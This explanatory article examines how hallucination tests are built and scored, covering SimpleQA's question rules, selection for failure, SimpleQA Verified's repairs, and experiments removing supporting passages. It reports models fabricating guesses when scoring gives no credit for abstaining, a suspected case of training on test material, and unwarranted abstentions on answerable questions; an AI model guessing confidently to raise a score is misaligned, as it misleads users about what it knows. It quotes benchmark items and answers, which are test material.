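# How Prompt Length, Context and Question Design Change Measured Hallucination in Language Models

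## What a hallucination test is made of

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a piece of text that is on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The text is fluent whether or not it is accurate. A hallucination is content that a model presents as fact but that is false or not supported by the text supplied to the model. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what the abbreviation PGGB stands for. The chatbots gave three different expansions, all wrong, and none answered "I don't know".

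A hallucination test measures how often a model hallucinates. Its designer asks the model a set of questions, checks the responses and reports the share that count as hallucinated, called the hallucination rate. Developers publish these rates when they release a model.

### Factuality and faithfulness

A hallucination test can check an answer against facts about the world or against the text supplied in the prompt. Agreement with the facts is called factuality, and agreement with the supplied text, whether or not that text is true, is called faithfulness. The prompt is everything the model receives: instructions, question and any supporting text. Surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) likewise sort hallucinations into failures of factuality and failures of faithfulness.

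An answer can pass one check and fail the other. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a test of machine-written summaries, gives the example of a passage that says water has a smell. A model that writes that water is odourless is factually correct but unfaithful to the passage, while one that repeats the passage's claim is faithful but factually wrong.

Which of these counts as the hallucination depends on the test. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that every test rests on three choices, often unstated: what counts as the truth, how much of it the model is given, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. In a summarisation test, the source document is the truth, the model is given all of it, and it always takes precedence over outside knowledge. In a general-knowledge quiz, the truth is the state of the world, and the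 model is given none of it and has to rely on memory. When two tests differ in these choices, the same sentence can count as a hallucination in one and not in the other.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) reject the two-way split in *HalluLens*. They reserve the word hallucination for output that conflicts with the model's training data or its input, and treat factuality as a separate problem. Their example is a model whose training data ends in September 2023. When asked about the latest Summer Olympics, it names Tokyo, although Paris has since hosted the Games. By their definition, the answer is false but not a hallucination, because it matches the training data. The distinction helps developers decide what to repair, but it is harder for outsiders to apply because few developers publish their training data. Bang and colleagues themselves build test questions from Wikipedia, assuming that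 most advanced models have trained on it. Most tests check answers against real-world facts or a supplied text, and a test that uses real-world facts would count the Tokyo answer as a hallucination.

### The models under test

A developer first trains a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. What the model can later recall from training without consulting a source is called its parametric knowledge, named after the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This knowledge is uneven. Kalai and colleagues proved, for a simplified setting, that a model at this stage will hallucinate on arbitrary facts such as birthdays at a rate of at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least roughly a fifth of all the birthdays wrong. Models rarely miss the names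 of capital cities, which appear often in training data.

The chatbots that people use are instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and answer users. This training reduces hallucination and also makes the model responsive to the wording of the test. An instruction to keep answers short, or to guess when unsure, can change the model's answer to the same question. Many such instructions appear in the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's message.

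### From a list of questions to a rate

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) studied how models handle incomplete questions. They took 142 factual questions from existing collections and wrote a complete and an incomplete version of each. The incomplete version left out the person or thing the question was about, so a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

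The choice of questions can greatly change the measured hallucination rate. OpenAI built the hallucination test in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety testing, from conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. The company warns that error rates should be much higher on this material than in ordinary use. For *FaithBench*, Bao and colleagues started with summaries from a public leaderboard run by the company Vectara and kept the passages for which automatic hallucination detectors disagreed about most of the summaries. Human annotators found unwanted hallucinations in 39% of the summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o, while Vectara's own figure for the model was 1.49%, according to TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did*. Selection may not explain the whole gap, because Vectara grades with an automatic detector rather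 than human annotators.

Next the designer decides what text to put in the prompt. In a closed-book test, the model gets the question without supporting text or search. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) uses this design to test recall of little-known facts. In an open-book test, the model gets supporting text or can search for it. In *NanoKnow* (2026), a study of small models with public training data, every model became much more accurate when given a passage containing the answer. On one question set, the models did better still with the passages that originally accompanied the questions than with ordinary passages from the training data. The study compares the original passages to an answer booklet and the ordinary ones to a textbook. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) points out that a correct open-book answer may come from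 the passage or from what the model already knew, and that the score alone cannot separate the two.

A test also includes instructions and limits on length. Sadi and colleagues used a closed-book test with the same system prompt throughout: "Answer the following question accurately and concisely." They also capped each response at 8,192 tokens. The request for concision leaves the exact length up to the model, whereas the cap stops the output. The cap was generous, but four responses from one model still reached it without returning any text. The researchers counted these as abstentions, the term for responses that decline to answer or say the answer is not known.

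To collect the answers, researchers mostly run the models with fixed settings. Sadi and colleagues set the randomness in token choice to its minimum and ran five models on both forms of every question, which gave 1,420 factual responses.

Grading takes more judgement. The grader may be a person or a judge model, which is a language model that marks another model's answers. Sadi and colleagues marked the responses themselves. In the closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a Google test suite, a judge model grades each response three times as correct, incorrect, not attempted or unknown. "Unknown" is for cases where the judge cannot determine whether the response matches the reference answer. Human graders can agree with each other and still apply the wrong rule. When Sadi and colleagues checked the labels against their own rules, both raters had marked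 many responses as incorrect that only asked which person or team the user meant. The rules classed such responses as abstentions. They relabelled 247 responses, about one in six of the total, and the new figures replaced those in an earlier version of the study.

The last step is to calculate the error rate, and a report needs to state the denominator it used. Sadi and colleagues, for example, divided wrong answers by attempted answers, leaving out abstentions. By this measure, the error rate was 39.1% for the complete questions and 52.0% for the incomplete ones, with the same models, system prompt and answer key.

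### One question in four versions

To see how much these choices change the task, consider an invented example in which the question is "In what year did the town of Marrowby open its first public library?" and the right answer is 1911.

In the version with a passage, the model also receives a paragraph of local history. It gives 1908 as the year a private reading room closed, 1911 as the year the public library opened and 1934 as the year the library moved to a larger building. The model can answer without knowing anything about Marrowby if it matches the right date to the right event, so an answer of 1934 is a reading error. If the paragraph misprinted the opening year as 1919, a model faithful to the passage would answer 1919, and a grader checking against the true date would mark it wrong.

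Without the passage, the question tests parametric knowledge. The opening of a small town's library may appear once in the training data or not at all. A model that gives the same wrong answer, 1934, has now made a different mistake. It failed to recall the date and produced a plausible year instead, which better reading would not prevent.

Adding "Be brief" to the version without the passage could raise or lower the measured hallucination rate. Without that instruction, the model might write a few sentences about libraries of the period and add that it is unsure of the exact year. To shorten the answer, it may cut the expression of doubt first, but a short answer also contains fewer statements that could be false. The study by Sadi and colleagues cannot show which effect is larger, because all its prompts asked for concise answers.

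The final change replaces "Be brief" with a sentence telling the model that it may say "I don't know". The model must now also judge whether a half-remembered date is reliable enough to state. It can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, whether it has no information about Marrowby or has learned the answer but is too cautious to give it. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) allows for the second case by including a closed-book run in which the prompt tells the model to answer from its own knowledge instead of declining, on the grounds that a model can hold information it is unwilling to assert.

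Kalai and colleagues measured this effect in GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, using the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA test. With no instruction about guessing, the model answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. The researchers then asked the same model the same questions, but told it how they would score the answers, with no credit for abstaining, and asked for its best guess. Correct answers rose to 21.8%, while wrong answers more than tripled to 76.7%. The share of questions the model declined fell by about 62 percentage points, of which about 6 became correct answers and 56 became errors.

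Real models can also be better at recall than at reading, or the reverse. Cheng and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% on closed-book questions and 36.2% on requests about a supplied document, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 30.7% and 69.9%. The two parts of the suite use different questions and grading, so the gap between one model's two scores is hard to interpret. But a difference in difficulty alone should have made both models score lower on the same part.

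### How much of the rate comes from the test

Published hallucination rates for a single model can therefore differ widely. TechRadar reported a rate of 1.4% for GPT-5 on Vectara's leaderboard, where models summarise a text they are given. In the experiments of Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 answered 49% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, and its average score fell to 0.05 when a point was deducted for each error. This implies that about 44% of its answers were wrong, roughly thirty times the Vectara rate. Both figures may be accurate, but neither is a general hallucination rate for GPT-5.

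Experiments that hold the model fixed and change one choice at a time can show how much of a reported rate comes from the test rather than the model. Comparing Vectara's figure with the SimpleQA result cannot show this, because the questions, the supplied text and the grading all differ. OpenAI published something close to such an experiment for the reasoning version of GPT-5 on FActScore, a benchmark built on requests for biographies. The rate was 3.7% in OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and 1.0% in the companion chart, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. Web access accounts for most of the difference, so a reader who saw only one of the rates would need to know which setting produced it.

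That information is sometimes missing. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy looked in an OpenAI system card for the method behind the company's internal hallucination benchmark and found "barely any details about the evaluation". The card did not even give the number of test items.

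## How the questions are written and selected

SimpleQA consists entirely of short factual questions. It is the test on which GPT-5-mini's wrong answers more than tripled when researchers asked the model to guess. OpenAI released it in 2024, and developers still publish scores on a later version. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules annotators followed when writing the questions and the steps used to select them. Most of the rules make the answers easier to check, and each narrows what the score measures.

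### Writing a question with one answer

Typical questions ask who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno) or on which American television station the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* debuted (KVOS-TV). Each question had to have a single, indisputable answer, so the annotators had to specify the kind of answer they wanted. They could ask in which city Barack and Michelle Obama met, but not where they met, since "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be correct. Similarly, they had to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when".

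A grader can mark such answers quickly and with little room for argument. But the test leaves out questions that call for an explanation, questions on which well-informed people disagree, and the loosely worded questions that people ask chatbots.

The answers also had to stay the same over time. An annotator who wanted to ask about Meredith's partner in the television series *Grey's Anatomy* had to name the season. Wei and colleagues did not allow annotators to add "as of 2023", because they thought it would make the questions contrived. Every question also had to be answerable by the end of 2023. These rules keep the answer key correct, but they exclude news, current office-holders and anything else that changes. The questions therefore rarely test whether a model gives outdated answers, such as Tokyo for the latest Summer Olympics.

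The first annotator supplied a link to a web page supporting their answer. A second annotator answered the question without seeing the first one's answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched and their sources came from at least two different websites. This removes many mistakes and any fact that appears on only one site. Wikipedia is among the sources for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, so most of the facts, though obscure, are easy to find online.

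To check the result, a third annotator answered 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and an automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. Wei and colleagues read all 56 and found that the grader had made a mistake in 15 cases, and that the third annotator had answered incompletely or misread a source in 13 others. The remaining 28 came from faults in the questions or the answer key, so the team estimates that about 3% of the test is faulty. One question asked for the distance between two cities without saying whether to drive or fly. Another asked when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve, a date on which reputable sources disagree. A model that knew every fact would lose about three percentage points to such faults. That matters little while models miss a large share of the questions, but it would matter a great deal near a perfect score.

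### Selecting for failure

The last rule was meant to make the test hard for OpenAI's best models, since models had become too good at older collections such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions for the scores to distinguish between them. Before submitting a question, an annotator marked four responses to it from OpenAI models as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If none was incorrect, the annotator had to write a different question. For most of the work, all four responses came from versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, the team used GPT-3.5 for one of the four so that some slightly easier questions would be accepted.

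Keeping only questions that a model has answered wrongly at least once can greatly raise its measured error rate, as an invented example shows. Suppose annotators write 1,000 questions. A model answers wrongly 1% of the time on 900 easy questions and 60% of the time on the other 100, so its error rate on the whole set is 6.9%. The annotators collect four independent responses from the model to each question and keep the question if any of the four is wrong. About 35 easy questions and 97 hard ones remain. When the model answers these questions again, it gets about 44% of them wrong. The rate rises because the selection removed most of the questions the model could answer, although the model itself has not changed.

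A SimpleQA error rate measures performance on hard questions. To work back from 44% to 6.9%, a reader would need to know how many questions the annotators discarded and how the model did on them. Even the lower figure would describe questions that people wrote while trying to make a model answer wrongly, which differ from the questions that users ask.

A question qualified for SimpleQA only if at least one of four GPT-4 responses to it was wrong. If all four declined to answer, the annotator had to start again. The rule therefore favours facts on which GPT-4 tended to guess over facts on which it tended to decline, which makes the test demanding for a model that guesses on the same ones.

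Choosing questions that one developer's models get wrong could also bias the results against that developer. Wei and colleagues checked for this by testing Anthropic's Claude models, which had not been used to select the questions. The Claude models also scored low, and they concluded that the questions are probably hard for advanced models in general. This is fair evidence against a large bias, but it does not rule out a bias of a few points.

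### What SimpleQA Verified changed

A year later, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) reported in *SimpleQA Verified* that the annotators had often repeated themselves. The test had 119 questions, nearly 3% of the total, about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. It also had smaller clusters about the codes of Indian transport offices and episodes of the cartoon *South Park*. Haas and colleagues suspect that the annotators' incentives caused this repetition. An annotator who has found one kind of question that models get wrong can produce many more by changing the name. A model with a single gap in its knowledge, for example about Colombian local history, then loses marks for it repeatedly.

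The team first kept only one question per source page, which cut the set from 4,326 to 3,095. When several questions shared a page, they chose at random among those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. If there were none, they chose at random from all the questions for that page. They also favoured difficult questions when removing near-duplicates and when balancing the topics and types of answer. After each step, they recalculated Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, using a measure that combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on the questions it attempted.

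| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove questions with very similar meaning | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions with very similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI developers' use of their pages | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 | 54.0 |
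| Resolve conflicting sources, non-numeric answers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Resolve conflicting sources, numeric answers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range of values for numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Drop questions that the leading models all answered correctly | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Repairing the questions and the answer key raised the score from 54.0 to 58.4. The researchers then dropped 73 questions (7%) that were too easy, to leave developers room for improvement. The score fell to 55.6, which reversed nearly two thirds of the gain from the repairs. Across all the models tested, the average score on the final set was almost the same as on the original because the repairs and the removals had sizeable effects that roughly cancelled out.

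They did not cancel out for every model. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, Claude Opus 4 lost 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 4.4, all statistically significant, while OpenAI's o4-mini gained 2.9. GPT-4o was one of the three models used to pick out difficult questions, and the two Claude models are successors to another of the three. One would expect this pattern if selection lowers the scores of the models used for it and their close relatives by a few points, although the new mix of topics may also have contributed.

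Selecting questions that models fail can also raise the share of faulty questions in a test. When the answer key is wrong, the grader marks correct answers wrong, and the question looks hard. Haas and colleagues removed 145 (12%) of the 1,218 questions left after balancing because of ambiguity or conflicting sources. Wei and colleagues had estimated that about 3% of questions were faulty. The two teams applied different checks, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the preference for questions that three strong models had missed probably explains part of the difference.

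Scores on SimpleQA Verified have since risen. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 54.5% of the questions correctly and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, 72.1%. In a DeepSeek comparison that ForkLog covered in April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score, 75.6%. DeepSeek's own V4 Pro scored 57.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 46.2% and GPT-5.4 45.3%.

Subtracting these figures from 100 does not give error rates, because the remainder includes questions that the model declined. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* describes how the research organisation runs the test itself. When it asked the questions without further instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began asking for the model's single best guess, which cut the average share of declined questions from 15% to under 1%, and it withdrew its earlier scores. It also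 suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct was trained on the test material. This risk exists for any test with public questions and grows as the test ages.

Later models have been tested on a different recall benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. An automated system wrote its 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 67%. This does not show a decline from Gemini's 75.6%, because the questions are different.

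### Open questions, multiple choice and yes/no

SimpleQA uses open questions, which require the model to produce the answer. A designer could instead test a fact with a yes-or-no question, such as "Did Michio Sugeno receive the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", or by offering four names to choose from. Both forms are easier to grade, but a model can often get them right without knowing the answer.

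Suppose a model knows the answers to 40% of a set of yes/no questions and guesses the rest at random. Half of its guesses turn out right, which adds 30 points and brings its score to 70%. The model made up its answers to 60% of the questions, but the measured error rate is only 30% because correct guesses are not counted as errors.

With four options, a quarter of the guesses turn out right, so the same model scores 55%. In general, a model that knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses among *m* options scores

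*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*.

Turned round, this gives an estimate of what the model knows from what it scored:

*k* = (*ms* − 1)/(*m* − 1).

The correction is accurate only if the guesses are random. If "yes" is the right answer to 60% of the questions, and the model says "yes" whenever it is unsure, it scores 76% with the same knowledge as before. The formula then gives 52% as the share of answers it knows, which is too high. A designer can prevent this error by making half of the right answers "no". Multiple choice has a similar weakness, because a model may rule out one or two options, or recognise a name it could not have produced unaided.

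Guessing also makes models look more alike. If a second model knows 60% of the answers, it scores 80% on the yes/no questions, and a 20-point gap in knowledge becomes a 10-point gap in scores. Telling the two models apart with the same statistical confidence would take about three times as many questions as in an open test.

Models can still answer open questions correctly by luck. When GPT-5-mini guessed instead of abstaining, about one guess in ten was right, and some of those probably reflected partial knowledge rather than chance. Random guessing on yes/no questions would be right about half the time, which is a good reason to prefer open questions for counting hallucinations.

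### Questions with no right answer

Some tests include questions that a model should not answer directly. A false-premise question assumes something untrue, such as "Who is the king of France now?" A nonexistent-entity question asks about a person, place or thing the designer made up. The question about Marrowby's first public library would be one if someone asked a real model, because the town is invented. The right response is to point out the false assumption or to say that the person, place or thing is unfamiliar.

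Any year the model gives for the library is a hallucination, but a model could get a perfect score by doubting everything. Haas and colleagues found the opposite mistake, doubt about a real person, when they reviewed responses to SimpleQA Verified. Asked for the full name of Juan Guzmán, a Colombian footballer born in 1988, a model replied that it could not find a player of that name and suggested that the name might be slightly different. That reply would have been correct in a test of invented footballers, but this player exists, and his full name is Juan Pablo Guzmán Perdomo.

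A fair test therefore needs real and invented subjects of similar obscurity, so that the model cannot succeed by treating every unfamiliar name the same way. Counting unnecessary abstentions as well as missing ones is another safeguard. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AbstentionBench* reports results on a test built from 20 datasets of unanswerable or underspecified questions. The scores include recall, the share of questions requiring abstention on which the model abstained, and precision, the share of its abstentions that were justified. Abstaining habitually raises recall but lowers precision.

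### How the wording affects the answer

Questions of the same form can still differ in how clearly they are worded. In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for features of wording associated with hallucination. The researchers, who work at the bank J.P. Morgan, put 369,837 questions from 13 existing datasets to one model, GPT-4o. They also used GPT-4o to label each question for features such as vagueness, negation and pronouns that refer to nothing in the question, and measured some grammatical features with separate software.

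Because a model may have memorised questions from well-known datasets, the team generated six paraphrases of each question and had GPT-4o answer them. They scored each answer by combining a judge model's verdict with two measures of how closely the text matched the reference answer. A question counted as "safe" if none of its six answers was hallucinated, "borderline" if one to three were, and "risky" if four or more were.

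The share of risky questions varied widely with the form of the question. It was 8.0% when the model had to find the answer in a supplied passage, 23.1% for multiple-choice questions and 44.5% for open questions. These figures do not isolate the effect of form, because the three groups came largely from different datasets and only the first group always had a passage to read. Lucky guesses also affect the multiple-choice figure. A model that guessed afresh at each of six yes/no paraphrases would get four or more wrong only about a third of the time, so most of the questions on which it was purely guessing would not be labelled risky.

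The team then used a regression, a statistical method that estimates the contribution of each feature while holding the others constant. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio of 2 means that questions with a feature have twice the odds of being in a riskier category. The ratio was 2.38 for questions that lacked specific detail, such as "Tell me about Tesla", which could refer to the company, its cars or its shares. It was 1.76 for questions with several subordinate clauses, 1.36 for those with a negation, and only 1.10 for those with rare words, which often trouble human readers. Questions with a clear, checkable answer had lower odds, with a ratio of 0.33.

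Vague questions might be riskier because they come from harder datasets, so Watson and colleagues compared vague and specific questions with similar sources and other features. The share of risky questions was still 20 to 21 percentage points higher among vague questions, and 8 to 10 points higher among questions with complex clauses. The team made no such estimate for questions with a clear answer, because about 93% of all the questions fell into that group and too few of the rest were comparable.

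These are associations, as Watson and colleagues acknowledge, and they come from one model and only English questions. Grading may also account for part of the effect. A vague question can have several reasonable answers while the answer key contains only one, so a grader may count a reasonable answer as a hallucination. Sadi and colleagues ran a far smaller experiment, but it gives better evidence that vagueness itself causes errors because it changed the wording directly. Their incomplete questions raised the error rate by about 13 percentage points.

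The large study also found a ratio of only 1.06 for questions that take something for granted, but this is weak evidence about the effect of false premises. The label applied to 87% of the questions, and most of what ordinary quiz questions take for granted is true. Longer questions appeared safer in the regression, although among open questions the risk rose with length. This difference is probably because the length included any supplied passage, and questions that come with a passage are both longer and easier to answer correctly.

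### Obscure questions and ordinary use

SimpleQA focuses on obscure facts, which models are more likely to get wrong than well-known ones such as the names of capital cities, and keeps the questions that a model has already answered incorrectly. A model can therefore get half of them wrong and still correctly answer nearly everything most people ask. The score is more informative for someone whose questions resemble the test, such as a local historian or a journalist checking who won a minor award. Obscure questions also help test whether a model admits when it doesn't know something, because it usually knows the answers to easy questions.

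Even for the historian, the score applies only to a chatbot working from memory. When Haas and colleagues gave models tools such as web search, performance on SimpleQA Verified was nearly perfect, because the models could easily look up facts that are hard to remember.

Models still get some easy questions wrong. Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test, measures how often models answer easy questions correctly on every attempt. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model scored 92.4%. Being right on every attempt is a stricter standard than being right once, so the remaining 7.6% is not an everyday error rate. Estimating that rate would require a sample of real requests, chosen without regard to whether any model had failed on them. Many would ask for explanations, advice or drafts, which SimpleQA does not include, and Wei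 and colleagues leave open whether accuracy in short answers carries over to long ones.

Ordinary questions can also be harder than SimpleQA's because they can be vaguely worded. SimpleQA's rules required annotators to specify the city, the season or the type of date, which excluded the vague wording that Watson and colleagues link to a much higher risk of hallucination. A model may therefore give wrong answers to vague questions about equally obscure subjects more often than it does on SimpleQA.

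## Removing the supporting context

Many question sets supply a passage with each question, which the model has to read to find the answer. Deleting the passages turns this open-book test into a closed-book one that no longer measures reading. The results then depend on how much the model can recall, how well it guesses and how readily it abstains, and a single hallucination rate does not separate these.

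### What can happen without the passage

In the Marrowby library example, the correct answer is 1911. Without the paragraph of local history, a model may still give that year because it memorized the date in training or guessed correctly. It may also give a wrong year such as 1934, or respond with "I don't know" or a request for the missing text.

Whether each of these responses is a hallucination depends on the task. If the model may use anything it knows, only a wrong year is a hallucination. But any year is unsupported when the model must answer only from supplied text, because it has nothing to base an answer on.

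| Response without the passage | If the model may use its memory | If the model must use only supplied text |
|---|---|---|
| "1911", remembered from training | Correct | Hallucination |
| "1911", a lucky guess | Correct, because the grader cannot tell | Hallucination |
| "1934" | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| "I don't know" | Abstention | Correct |
| "Could you send me the passage?" | Abstention | Correct |

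The answer key can introduce another error because it usually comes from the deleted passage. If that passage misprinted 1911 as 1919, a grader would mark the true date wrong, even though the model never saw the misprint.

Many tests also treat asking for the missing passage and declining to answer as the same response, although asking is more useful to someone who has the passage. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave three models 200 sets of partial medical evidence. Each model could decide on a diagnosis, ask for more information or defer to a clinician. The models disagreed about what to do in 137 of the 200 cases. A test that recorded only "answered" or "abstained" would have missed any disagreement between asking and deferring.

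### Questions that depend on their passage

Some questions make no sense without their passage. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) separates datasets about general knowledge, where the passage helps, from datasets about the passage itself. A model may know the answer to "Who is the current president?" without any text, but it cannot know what "the narrator" of an unnamed story meant by a remark. The researchers therefore measured recall only on general-knowledge datasets.

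Questions within one dataset can differ in the same way. SQuAD contains questions that crowd workers wrote about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Researchers read 500 of these questions for *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension* (2017) and judged that 67.4% made sense on their own. Another 22.6% needed the title of the article, such as "What individual is the school named after?", from the article on Harvard University. The remaining 10% needed the paragraph, such as "What was the first step in the reforms?" A model that sees only the question about the school might answer "Elihu Yale", which is correct for Yale University but doesn't match the only answer in the key, John Harvard.

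Questions in a conversation can also depend on the earlier turns to make sense, as some do in *QuAC*. Choi, He and colleagues (2018) collected its roughly 100,000 questions by having one crowd worker question another about a Wikipedia text that the questioner could not see. Trivia questions can be incomplete too. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) used a language model to flag underspecified questions in several well-known datasets. The share flagged ranged from about 16% in TriviaQA to more than half in FRAMES. When the researchers rewrote these questions to be complete, without changing the answer key, models scored higher.

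*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) lists three reasons why a question may be unanswerable: the question leaves something out, the supplied text leaves it out, or nobody knows the answer. Deleting a passage removes information from the supplied text, and it also leaves the question incomplete if the question contains a phrase that refers to the passage, such as "the school". A designer therefore needs self-contained questions to measure recall and questions that depend on the passage to test whether models notice missing information.

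### An experiment with four kinds of context

*Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations* (Wen, Howe and Wang, 2024) compared how six models responded to the same questions with and without the right passage. The models, all now old, were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and four smaller models that anyone can download: Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and Flan-T5.

The questions came from four datasets. SQuAD2 extends SQuAD with questions that look answerable but have no answer in their passage, and these make up half of its test set. PubmedQA and BioASQ contain yes/no questions about biomedical research. QASPER contains yes/no and open questions that specialists asked about particular computer science papers.

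Wen and colleagues tested each model under four conditions: the question with its own passage, with no passage, with a passage from a random other question, and with its own passage followed by a random one. Every prompt let the model abstain by including the sentence "Answer Unanswerable when you are not sure about the answer", or nearly the same words. They set the randomness in token choice to its minimum.

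The table gives the share of answerable SQuAD2 questions on which each model abstained. In the columns where the model has the right passage, every abstention is a mistake.

| Model | Own passage | No passage | Random passage | Own and random passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 4.4% | 95.6% | 99.8% | 3.5% |
| Llama 2 | 44.7% | 59.5% | 99.5% | 67.5% |
| Vicuna | 21.1% | 49.4% | 94.9% | 29.3% |
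| GPT-3.5 | 3.7% | 40.8% | 99.2% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o | 5.1% | 40.0% | 100.0% | 5.1% |
| Mistral | 0.8% | 13.3% | 84.1% | 1.0% |

Without a passage, GPT-4o still answered 60% of the questions. This is not a hallucination rate, because many SQuAD2 questions can be answered from general knowledge. For example, a model may well have learned in training which German poet was descended from Huguenots. Wen and colleagues accept that a good model would answer some of the questions without the passage.

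QASPER is a clearer test because few people outside a research group could answer questions about that group's paper from memory. GPT-4o's abstention rate on answerable questions rose from 41.1% with the passage to 97.5% without it, and GPT-3.5's rose from 15.0% to 88.8%. Wen and colleagues examined a sample of the QASPER questions that GPT-3.5 had answered without the passage. About half contained words such as "they" or "this study", which the model had no way to link to particular authors or a particular study. Another 30% or so were general questions, such as "What is a soft label?", that can be answered without the paper.

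Removing the passage can also make a model worse at recognizing that a question has no answer. On the unanswerable half of SQuAD2, GPT-4o abstained 83.5% of the time with the passage and 66.9% without it, and three other models also abstained less often without it. For example, when GPT-3.5 was asked without the passage which lake contains part of the Rhine Falls, it answered Lake Constance, from which the Rhine flows, but no lake contains part of the falls. A model given a passage about the falls might notice that the passage names no such lake.

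An overall score does not show these changes. Mistral scored 38.5 on SQuAD2 with the right passages and 43.1 with random ones, on a measure of how closely the wording matches the answer key. The score rose because "Unanswerable" is the right answer to half the questions, and with random passages Mistral abstained on 84.2% of that half, up from 24.9%. It also abstained on 84.1% of the other half, which it could have answered with the right passages.

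### Why an irrelevant passage differs from none

On SQuAD2, every model abstained far more often when given a random passage than when given no passage, although neither condition supplied the answer. This is probably because the model can check a passage for the answer. If the question is about a poet and the passage is about boilers, the model can detect that the answer is missing. Without a passage, it has to estimate how reliable its own memory is, which is harder.

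The instructions also differed between the two conditions. With a random passage, the prompt still told the model to answer "using the following documents", but Wen and colleagues removed that phrase when there was no passage. Answering from memory therefore went against the instructions only when the prompt included an irrelevant passage. This difference in wording may explain part of GPT-4o's rise from 40% to 100%, and separating its effect from that of the passage would require identical instructions in both conditions.

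The pattern also depends on the questions. In the study's table, five of the six models abstained slightly more on QASPER with no passage than with a random one, although the accompanying text describes the reverse. The models could rarely answer these questions from memory, so being free to do so would have made little difference.

An earlier experiment is consistent with the SQuAD2 results. Feldman, Foulds and Pan (2023), in *Trapping LLM "Hallucinations" Using Tagged Context Prompts*, asked seven OpenAI models for answers with sources and counted the web links that did not work. Without any passage, 1,715 prompts produced 2,445 links, of which 1,605 were bad. The same number of prompts with passages, most of them on the wrong subject, produced only 48 links, of which 36 were bad. Replies to mismatched passages usually pointed out that the passage did not fit the question. There were fewer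 bad links because the models gave fewer links overall; the share that were bad rose from 66% to 75%. The link counts also don't show whether the rest of each answer was true.

### Yes/no questions and the wording of the prompt

Flan-T5 had the highest abstention rate on SQuAD2 without passages, but it never abstained on PubmedQA, with or without passages. The cause seems to be the prompt, which told models to answer only "yes", "no" or "Unanswerable". When Wen and colleagues removed the instruction about yes/no answers, Flan-T5 abstained on 84% of PubmedQA questions without a passage and on 80% of BioASQ questions, up from zero on both datasets.

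The same change had the opposite effect on GPT-3.5, whose abstention rate on PubmedQA fell from 77.7% to 48.1%. Changing the word for abstaining from "Unanswerable" to "Maybe" lowered Vicuna's rate on PubmedQA from 89.5% to 9.0%. A ranking of these models by how often they abstain would therefore depend heavily on a few words in the prompt.

The BioASQ results look odd beside the others. No model abstained when it had the right passage, which is correct because every question has an answer. No model abstained with a random passage either, but with no passage, GPT-4o abstained on 45.7% of the questions and GPT-3.5 on 36.4%, the reverse of the SQuAD2 pattern.

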